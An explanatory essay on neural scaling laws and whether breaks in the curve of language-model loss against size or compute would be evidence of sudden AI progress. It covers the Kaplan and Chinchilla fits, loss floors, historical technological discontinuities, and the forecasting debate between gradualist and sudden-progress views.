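# Breaks in the relation between model size and performance as evidence about sudden AI progress

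## Scaling curves, and what counts as a break in one

A scaling curve is a graph of an AI model's performance against its size, or against the amount of text or computation used to train it, under a fixed training method. For language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, these curves have been remarkably smooth. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a team mostly at OpenAI, introduced the curves in their present form, and developers have since used them to plan training runs too expensive to repeat. Forecasters use them to argue that if performance improved along one smooth curve while models grew a millionfold, it will probably keep improving gradually. A break in the curve would count against that argument. But people use the word "break" for several different shapes, and one of them can appear in a graph even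 when the underlying relation hasn't changed.

### What the loss measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions over an enormous amount of text. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have assigned higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Later stages train the model to follow instructions or reason at length, but the curves discussed here concern pretraining.

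Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting each next token of text it has not seen. The error for each token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 at three successive places, its errors would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, and its loss would be their average, 1.03. Lower is better. A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 0, while one that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would score 10.8.

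Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.03 gives a perplexity of 2.8, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining progress in log-perplexity, with GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT) at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91.

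Those two figures were measured on OpenAI's own code, so they aren't comparable to a loss on web pages, because code is more predictable than prose. The loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict but fewer in number. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports a rare clean comparison between companies, in which Microsoft scored its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, using OpenAI's tokens. When developers use different tokens, they can instead divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes, which gives bits per byte. This corrects for different tokens but not for different test texts.

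*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training compute, *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, *C* is about 6*ND*. The factor is six because making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, reports detailed operation counts for six smaller models, with totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6*ND* estimate.

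### The power law

Smooth curves of this kind are older than chatbots. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues then fitted such laws to the loss of language models, varying size, data and compute. For models with plenty of text, trained until they had more or less stopped improving, the law was

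L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc about 8.8 × 10^13.

The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion parameters and 1.99 for ten billion. Any tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84, because Nc cancels in the ratio and leaves only 10^(−0.076). Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the relation is a straight line with a slope of −0.076. Nc has no deeper meaning, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, because its value depends on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens.

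"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" tested models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure for ten billion is an extrapolation. The paper found no departure from the line among its largest models. It also recognised that the line must eventually flatten, because it heads towards a loss of zero and text is partly unpredictable.

### The loss floor

Hoffmann and colleagues built that limit into the equation. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

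L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss floor, also called the irreducible loss: the score of an ideal predictor, which still cannot know what is unknowable. The term with *N* is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Everything above the floor is reducible loss. (Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan's team about how to divide compute between parameters and text, mainly because the earlier runs had shared a single training schedule and used smaller models.)

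The published numbers contain a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the same equation again. They got a floor of 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to two decimals had made the error worse. The correction matters for breaks because two fits can give similar losses but very different estimates of how much of the loss can still be removed. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the published equation gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible, while the corrected one gives 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible.

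*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents Kaplan's laws as the starting point, and says that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. That percentage is not constant, though, if the equation includes a floor on the loss. The table uses the corrected fit and assumes unlimited text, so the *D* term vanishes. Its last two rows are for models larger than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the fit.

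| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Reducible loss ÷ row above | Total loss ÷ row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.796 | 2.613 | | |
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.174 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 1.978 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.889 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.850 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The reducible loss shrinks by the same factor at every step, so it makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss at first shrinks by a factor close to Kaplan's 0.84, but its curve then flattens until a tenfold increase in size lowers it by only 2%. The slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is −α(L − E)/L, the exponent times the reducible share of the loss, and that share falls as the model improves. The equation therefore predicts this flattening without any new obstacle at 100 billion parameters.

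The obvious remedy is to subtract the floor before plotting, but this requires knowing the floor. If the true value is 1.817, as in the table, and the analyst subtracts 1.84, the successive factors are 0.43, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.19, and the line bends downwards as if progress were speeding up sharply. If the analyst subtracts 1.79, the factors are 0.47, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.60, and progress falsely appears to slow down. Both errors are smaller than the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for the floor. An apparent change of slope near the floor is therefore weak evidence unless it persists across a range of plausible values for *E*.

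A floor measured on one text does not carry over to another, because it is the uncertainty that remains about that text's next token once a reader has taken in everything before it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats this uncertainty as falling with the length of the preceding passage, so a model that can take in more context has a lower floor. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted Hoffmann's equation to C4, a different collection of web text, and got a floor of 1.87, which is close enough to 1.82 that the difference could be noise. OpenAI's losses of under 0.8 on its own code are stronger evidence that floors differ between texts, since they are far below both figures. OpenAI does not know the floor for that code, and expects apparent progress to slow as its models approach it.

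A slower fall in loss near the floor may not mean slower progress in anything people care about. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) could study models close to the floor because they worked with small images as well as text. On images of 8 by 8 pixels, their fit puts a billion-parameter model only about 0.02 nats per token above a floor of 3.12. They then further trained models of somewhat larger images to recognise the objects shown. The error on that task kept falling along a power law at model sizes where the original loss was already levelling off towards its floor, so the last small reductions in loss evidently reflected useful information. They could not yet estimate a floor for language.

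### Axes and fits

A curve's steepness also depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. The table above varies *N* alone, but a developer with a growing budget would increase *N* and *D* together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio between them stays nearly constant because the exponents α and β are almost equal. If the developer always uses the best ratio, both terms shrink as *C* raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.18 with the corrected values. Ten times the compute then leaves 66% of the reducible loss, whereas ten times the parameters with unlimited text left 45%. Both figures come from the same equation, but a graph that switched between parameters and compute halfway along its horizontal axis would show a bend.

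Fitted curves in general deserve some suspicion. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting procedure can change the conclusion, and that many papers leave out details a reader would need to check their results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's equation on Hoffmann's own data. The equation described the runs well when fitted to all of them, but when it was fitted only to runs that used less compute, its predictions for the rest got worse as the gap in compute widened. So when a large model misses the prediction, the cause may be a poor extrapolation rather than a sudden change at that size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues, rightly it seems, that a scaling law is a local empirical model and should not be treated as a universal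 theorem.

### Four shapes that people call a break

In the following invented figures for reducible loss, the floor is known exactly, and ten times the parameters halve the reducible loss up to 10 billion parameters. Beyond that size, the figures depart from this rule.

| Parameters | Old rule continues | Slope turns faster | Slope turns slower | Jump in level | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
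| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

A break in the strict sense is a lasting change of slope. If the slope changes towards faster improvement, each tenfold increase in size cuts the reducible loss to a quarter, and the advantage over the old rule keeps growing. The 100-billion-parameter model does as well as a model ten times its size would have done under the old rule, and the trillion-parameter model does as well as one a hundred times its size. This kind of break would trouble a forecaster of gradual progress most. If the slope changes towards slower improvement, a tenfold increase removes only a fifth of the reducible loss. That is also a break, but it is evidence of diminishing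 returns, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a sign of coming leaps.

A jump changes the level of a scaling curve but not its slope. If the reducible loss drops to half of what the old rule gives and then keeps halving with each tenfold increase in size, as before, the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in size at both 100 billion and a trillion parameters. Better methods seem to have produced this shape in the early experiments. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reports that improvements in model design moved the curves down without making them steeper, and that nothing in its experiments had changed the exponent. Strictly speaking, a new design starts a new scaling curve because the method is no longer fixed, but a graph that mixes old and new models will show a drop.

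At 100 billion parameters, the faster slope and the jump both give a value of 0.05, so we cannot tell them apart from a single surprising model of that size. We need results from at least one larger model, and probably several, because real measurements scatter.

A plateau means that further growth brings no improvement. It can reflect a real limit of the method, but it can also occur because one input, such as training data, is held fixed. Under the corrected Hoffmann equation, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of text will never get below a loss of about 2.17, however many parameters it has, because the *D* term stays at 0.36. More text would lower the loss again. Poor training settings can have a similar but milder effect. In the 2017 experiments, some language models began to drift off the power law as the training set grew, and adjusting the batch size (how many examples go into each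 update) and learning rate (how large the update is) usually recovered a good part of the lost performance.

Real curves can also turn gradually. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposed an equation for such curves, the smoothly broken power law, which joins straight segments on logarithmic axes with rounded bends. The equation was needed mostly for measures other than loss. According to the paper, loss on the kind of text a model trained on usually, though not always, follows a plain power law, while scores on particular tasks can turn sharply or even get worse for a while as models grow.

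### Discontinuities, measured in years

Sudden progress can also be measured in years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for abrupt advances in ships, bridges, explosives and much else. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. It divides the latest advance by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that passed. In the group's example, a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention has since taken it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

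A discontinuity equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of chess programs in 2007, which suddenly advanced by a bit over five years of earlier progress. That fits the general definition of a discontinuity but is too small to count as even moderate. Fast-moving fields need a larger jump to reach the same threshold. To cover ten years of progress, a measure that grows by 2% a year has to rise by only 22%, while one that doubles every year has to rise a thousandfold.

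The yardstick shares some weaknesses with scaling curves. Its result depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. For the tonnage of Royal Navy warships, AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities when it assumed linear or exponential growth and none when it assumed a hyperbola. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed trend by 19 years in 1956, and average growth in the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. In such cases, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally requires two fast points in a row before counting a new, steeper trend. This is a rough way to handle the ambiguity of the single 0.05 above.

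But the yardstick has time on its horizontal axis, whereas a scaling curve has model size. Under the invented rule, ten times the parameters halve the reducible loss. Suppose developers have been making models ten times larger every two years, and then someone waits two years and trains a model a million times larger. Its loss is exactly what the old curve predicts, so the scaling curve has no break. But twelve years of progress at the old rate have happened in two, which is a discontinuity of ten years. A scaling curve can also break while the trend over time stays the same. If each tenfold increase in size starts to quarter the reducible loss, and developers simultaneously slow to one tenfold increase every four years, the loss still halves every two years.

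## Why a break would tell us something about sudden progress

Forecasters care about breaks because many of them have drawn a conclusion from the lack of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining loss has followed one smooth curve while training compute grew by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and it will stay on that curve.
2. A model's abilities follow its loss, so a small improvement in loss brings a small improvement in what the model can do.
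3. Developers add compute at a steady rate.
4. We can therefore foresee roughly what the next models will be able to do, and progress towards very capable AI will be gradual.

The argument depends on the claim that model size grows at a steady rate, which people often leave out. Without that claim, a sudden increase in size can cause a leap in performance even if the curve has no break. "Gradual" progress here means progress without leaps, which can still be fast. For example, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a leading defender of the gradual view, thinks that once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

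### Two forecasts that rest on the curve

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors estimated when AI would be able to transform the economy. Cotra's central method started with the computation a human brain performs, multiplied it by ten because artificial networks would probably be less efficient, and converted this into a number of parameters. Scaling laws then gave the number of training examples a model of that size would need. The computation needed for each example depended on the "horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has helped or hurt. For GPT-3 the horizon length is one token, which a person would process in about a quarter of a second, but it might be 100,000 times longer for a task whose results take days to judge. Cotra combined several such estimates with other biological comparisons and forecast when developers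 could afford the compute, with a median of about 2053.

By early 2026 that date looked roughly twenty years too late, although the scaling laws had mostly held. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make each unit of compute about 30% more effective every year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by such gains, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that the forecast required effective compute to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

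Cotra acknowledged that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and she assumed a slower pace for transformative AI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. On either account, a forecaster can correctly predict that the curve will stay smooth and still miss the date by decades.

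In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the curve to forecast test scores. He took the published results of eight models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3, and sorted the tests into 11 categories. He rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and the best achievable result as one, then plotted them against the logarithm of each model's loss. A plot against size would have been misleading because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which was far more than the small ones needed and made them look unusually good for their size. Finnveden then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan and colleagues' laws to calculate how much compute it would take to lower the loss further.

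The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data while the other is large and trained on little. On that assumption, GPT-3 scored about where the trend in smaller models predicted. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and more likely than not no more than five or six. Finnveden concluded that scaling alone was less likely to cause a big surprise, though sudden algorithmic advances or increases in spending still might. When he added GPT-4 to the graphs in 2023, comparable scores existed for only four of the tests. GPT-4 beat the forecast on one, fell short on two and matched it on the fourth, and its average was on the trend.

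Some of the smoothness came from how Finnveden averaged the scores. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose steeply. Arithmetic had ten tests, about twice as many as the typical category, so an average over all tests turned sharply upwards at the end. Finnveden instead gave each category equal weight, which made the upturn much milder. Equal weighting is sensible for measuring breadth of ability but poor for predicting when models will learn arithmetic.

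### What a break would reveal

A break towards faster improvement would suggest that larger models had started to learn in a new way. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes one way this could happen. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition, so at first it memorises. But no network can memorise all the arithmetic in an internet-sized collection of text, and after enough examples the general method becomes the simplest way to predict it. If only arithmetic switches from memorisation to a general method, the average loss will hardly change. The slope would change noticeably only if many skills switched at about the same model size, or if the new method helped with most kinds of text.

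A turn towards slower improvement would more likely mean that developers had reached a limit, such as a shortage of text. Branwen had half expected such a slowdown. The curves had seemed to be starting to bend with several large models before GPT-3, and he thought further growth might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its performance still followed the trend. This was evidence against an imminent slowdown, and it raised Branwen's estimate of how far scaling would go. It is much weaker evidence about whether performance would jump suddenly at larger sizes.

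A break can also result merely from a flaw in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues published one law relating loss to compute and another relating it to parameters and data, and Finnveden pointed out that the two contradict each other at about a trillion parameters. Beyond that size, the compute law predicts a given loss from fewer operations than the other law allows, so at least one of them had to fail. Hoffmann and colleagues' later fit then changed the forecast a great deal. A commenter on Finnveden's follow-up post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, estimated by eye that performance once thought to need 10^27 operations now needed only 10^25. The new models would have looked like a large leap compared with the old line, but the leap came from earlier developers having divided their compute badly between parameters and text.

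### How far a break should move a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives odds of 1 to 4 that progress will be sudden, a probability of 20%. The forecaster also thinks that a break towards faster improvement has a 50% probability if progress is going to be sudden and a 10% probability if it is going to be gradual. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who sees a break should multiply the odds by 50/10, or 5. The odds become 5 to 4, and the probability of sudden progress rises to about 56%.

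We can check this by imagining 100 possible worlds. Progress is sudden in 20 of them, and 10 of those have a break. It is gradual in the other 80, and 8 of those have a break. Progress is therefore sudden in 10 of the 18 worlds with a break, or about 56%, and in 10 of the 82 worlds without one, or about 12%. So a break raises the probability of sudden progress by about 36 percentage points from the initial 20%, while a smooth curve lowers it by about 8.

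These results depend heavily on the two likelihoods, as the table shows. The prior stays at 20% throughout.

| Assumption | Chance of a break if progress is sudden | Chance of a break if progress is gradual | Probability of sudden progress after a break | After no break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 56% | 12% |
| Breaks are common in gradual worlds too | 0.50 | 0.30 | 29% | 15% |
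| Sudden progress rarely shows up in the loss | 0.15 | 0.10 | 27% | 19% |
| Analysts report a break in 30% of smooth curves | 0.65 | 0.37 | 31% | 12% |

If sudden progress rarely shows up in the loss, a smooth curve provides almost no reassurance, because it lowers the probability of sudden progress by only one percentage point. False alarms make a reported break much less informative, but a smooth curve remains as informative as before, because they make the same share of smooth curves look broken whether progress is sudden or gradual.

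Forecasters have to base the likelihoods on a view about how sudden progress would happen, because there is no sample of worlds with sudden AI progress from which to measure them. The two sides disagree about how it would happen. The likelihoods also depend on how large a change counts as a break and how much growth in compute the forecaster will observe. A forecaster who settles these questions after looking at the graph can get nearly any answer.

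Tenfold increases in compute also should not all be counted as independent tests. If they were independent, five results of "no break", each with the original likelihoods, would cut the probability of sudden progress from 20% to 1.3%. But if a new way of learning appears only above a certain size, performance will follow a smooth trend in all the smaller models whether or not the change is coming, so the fifth result adds little to the first.

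### Objections to the premises

Most of the dispute concerns the claim that abilities follow loss. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* places Christiano among the "gradualists", who expect continuous progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the "catastrophists", who expect an abrupt change around human level. Yudkowsky's view doesn't require a break in the loss curve. Debating Christiano in 2021, he said that the percentage fall in loss tells us almost nothing about how far GPT-3 had advanced beyond GPT-2. He also argued that after any abrupt event, someone can find a quantity that changed smoothly beforehand. In his example, chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He conceded that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

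GPT-3 gives this objection some support. Its loss was about what the scaling laws predicted, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could barely do. Branwen found nothing in the standard test scores that would have predicted the range of what it could write. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made the point more generally in his 2022 essay series "More Is Different for AI". The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that are hard to guess from the parts. Enough uranium packed together starts a nuclear reaction, though a small amount does nothing special. Steinhardt expects larger AI models to differ in kind from smaller ones in much the same way.

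In the discussion under Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress, judged by loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that no single measure is the one that matters. He said a leap in any strategically important ability, such as reasoning or writing code, would be enough to change the situation, even if the loss stayed on its curve. He agreed that GPT-3 was probably not such a leap. If he is right, a forecaster who wants to rule out sudden progress has to check many curves, and the chance that at least one of them jumps is higher than the chance that any particular one does.

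However, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) finds that overall scores rise fairly smoothly along an S-shaped curve, across models of 36 sizes spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. So the claim that abilities follow loss is much better supported for broad averages than for particular abilities, which are what Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Kokotajlo all worry about.

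Even smooth progress in every component can produce a leap in something people care about. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of transatlantic travel. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles later brought a similar leap in the delivery of weapons, and Grace thinks that someone watching the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted it. The argument's conclusion that change will be gradual and foreseeable therefore combines two separate claims, since we may be able to foresee a sudden change.

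The claim about steady growth in compute looks stronger, at least for the size of leap that money could buy. One commenter on Sempere's post estimated that a secret effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of AI projects at the time. Compute was growing so fast that ordinary progress would have matched that increase in slightly under four years, though four years of progress arriving at once would still shock everyone outside the project.

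Christiano's case for gradual progress rests mainly on competition. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have transformed the world. He therefore predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the 2021 debate, he added that large leaps mostly happen where few people are trying, whereas transformative AI will be worth so much money that many well-funded researchers will already have made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive advance could come from a line of research that people had neglected since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening. A break in the loss curve would therefore weaken his position less than a neglected method suddenly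 overtaking the mainstream would.

### How often other technologies have jumped

The 20% prior in the worked example was invented, but the history of technology offers some guidance on what it should be. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from its researchers, readers and online appeals, and kept those that looked promising and had usable data. This left 38 trends in 21 broad areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and twelve (32%) contained one that was both large (a century or more) and robust. The George Washington Bridge is a typical case. The record span for a suspension bridge grew by an average of 3.8 metres a year from 1826 to 1929, and in 1931 this bridge added more than 500 metres (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*).

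The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched for jumps. AI Impacts warns that its sample is probably heavily skewed towards them, and treats the percentage as a loose upper bound. In a separate assessment, AI Impacts puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and is unconvinced, though not decisively, by the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception. But after the survey, Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had previously believed.

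Two patterns in the survey are relevant to scaling curves. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a change of slope is a warning of discontinuities as well as of faster progress. Discontinuities were also concentrated in what she calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Trends in features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Pretraining loss is closer to an overall measure of performance, which developers work on directly, while skill at arithmetic is more like a feature. By this analogy, we should expect loss to be smoother than individual abilities, so we could infer little about those abilities from a smooth loss curve.

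Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for "large and robust", which gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%.

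This method may be biased, because Wikipedia's editors may favour inventions that are famous or from English-speaking countries, and Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. The guess of one third was reasonable. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey found that it had covered seven of Sempere's plausibly big cases and confirmed three, all large and robust. The same commenter noted that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. But Sempere checked and found big discontinuities equally common in broad and narrow categories, at 24%. For AI, he raised the estimate from 10% to about 30%, partly because of GPT-3, and said that he had no principled way to make the adjustment.

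AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress is very high for a field as fast as AI. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Alexander reports, ten years of progress is an increase of about 20 billion times. A hundredfold jump would equal slightly less than two years of progress, too small for the survey to include.

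## Curves against size and trends against the calendar

Most graphs of AI progress plot performance against time. They are easier to draw than scaling curves, because release dates are public and few developers disclose how much compute a model took. But each year developers spend more, find better methods and collect better text, and a graph against time combines the effects of all three.

To separate these influences, we can write performance at date *t* as

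f(C(t) × A(t)),

where *C* is the training compute of the models at that date and *A* is the gain from better algorithms and data, measured against a fixed earlier method. (This *A* has nothing to do with the constant in Hoffmann's equation.) The product is effective compute. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that the methods of 2022 needed for the same loss, then *A* is 10 relative to 2022, and a run of 10^25 operations counts as 10^26. The function *f* is the scaling curve of the earlier method.

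The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rates of *C* and *A* add up. By the chain rule, the slope of the calendar trend is the slope of *f* against the logarithm of effective compute, multiplied by the sum of those growth rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. If efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. With the exponent of −0.18 from the corrected Hoffmann fit, the reducible loss then falls each year to 61% of its previous value. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, the loss falls only to 72%. The calendar trend then shows a clear break towards slower improvement, even though *f* has not changed.

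*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) derives several calendar trends from one scaling curve by keeping the exponent fixed and varying how often efficiency doubles. In one case, efficiency never doubles and compute accumulates at a constant rate, as it would if a developer kept the same machines running. Each doubling of total compute then takes twice as long as the last, and progress over time becomes very slow.

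The table shows how various events would change each kind of graph, assuming that a better method saves the same share of compute at every model size.

| Event | Performance against date | Performance against compute |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | Jump, then the old slope | No change |
| Spending grows faster from now on | Break towards faster improvement | No change |
| One better algorithm or dataset | Jump, then the old slope | A new curve, parallel to the old one |
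| Such improvements arrive more often | Break towards faster improvement | New parallel curves in quicker succession |
| A developer holds a model back for a year | The model appears a year late | No change |
| Larger models start to learn in a new way | Break towards faster improvement | Break towards faster improvement |

Only the last event changes *f*. A forecaster who sees a calendar trend speed up therefore has at least three other explanations to rule out before concluding that *f* has changed. This applies to the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 and to recent accelerations in benchmark indices.

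Plotting performance against effective compute can still hide a break in *f* if the analyst estimates *A* from the models' performance. A model that does surprisingly well gets a higher *A*, which moves it back onto the curve. To detect the break, the analyst has to hold the method fixed or measure *A* in separate experiments.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the training compute of the largest models normally grows tenfold a year, with no change in method. Four months after the last record-setting model, a developer trains one with ten times as much compute. On the calendar trend that step takes a year, so the new model is eight months early. Its reducible loss is 66% of its predecessor's, exactly as the scaling curve predicts.

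The shape of the calendar trend depends on how fast compute grows next, even though the models lie on the same scaling curve in every case. If nobody trains a larger model for the remaining eight months, the trend catches up and the lead disappears. If growth resumes immediately at tenfold a year, the lead stays at eight months and the calendar trend shows a jump. If another tenfold step follows every four months, compute grows a thousandfold a year and the calendar trend becomes three times as steep.

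Suppose that researchers find a method that halves the compute needed for any given loss. *A* doubles, and the reducible loss at any given level of compute falls by 12%, a visible drop on a graph of loss against compute. But if such a method arrives every eight months, the calendar trend already includes its effect, and the next one keeps the line straight. Two years without one would bend the trend towards slower improvement. If three arrived in the same month, while compute kept growing fivefold a year, progress would jump about nine months ahead of the trend.

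### The dispute over GPT-3

The largest well-known language models grew fiftyfold between 2018 and February 2020, from the 340 million parameters of Google's BERT to the 17 billion of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. OpenAI then raised the record tenfold in under four months by publishing GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020.

Sempere's suggestion that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity started an argument in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*. One commenter saw continuous progress in GPT-3's loss and pointed out that OpenAI had simply bet that a scaling law would continue to hold. Another answered that the test should be how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity achieved and how long it took to train, regardless of the scaling law or the researchers' reasons. The first commenter replied that when better results come from spending more along a predicted curve, any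 discontinuity is in investment. The commenter added that we can judge from budgets whether a huge leap is feasible, which we can't do for an unknown invention. The reply was that several of the historical jumps in AI Impacts' survey had also come from jumps in investment.

A participant who looked up the numbers found evidence for both sides. The graphs in OpenAI's paper showed no discontinuity in loss, but a tenfold increase in model size within months might well break the earlier exponential trend.

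A second argument took place in 2021, in the thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. A commenter plotted the best scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, by date. GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend, which the commenter called a discontinuity but not a shocking one. Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He argued that trends continue only because somebody finds the next method when the last one runs out, so appealing to the trend explains nothing.

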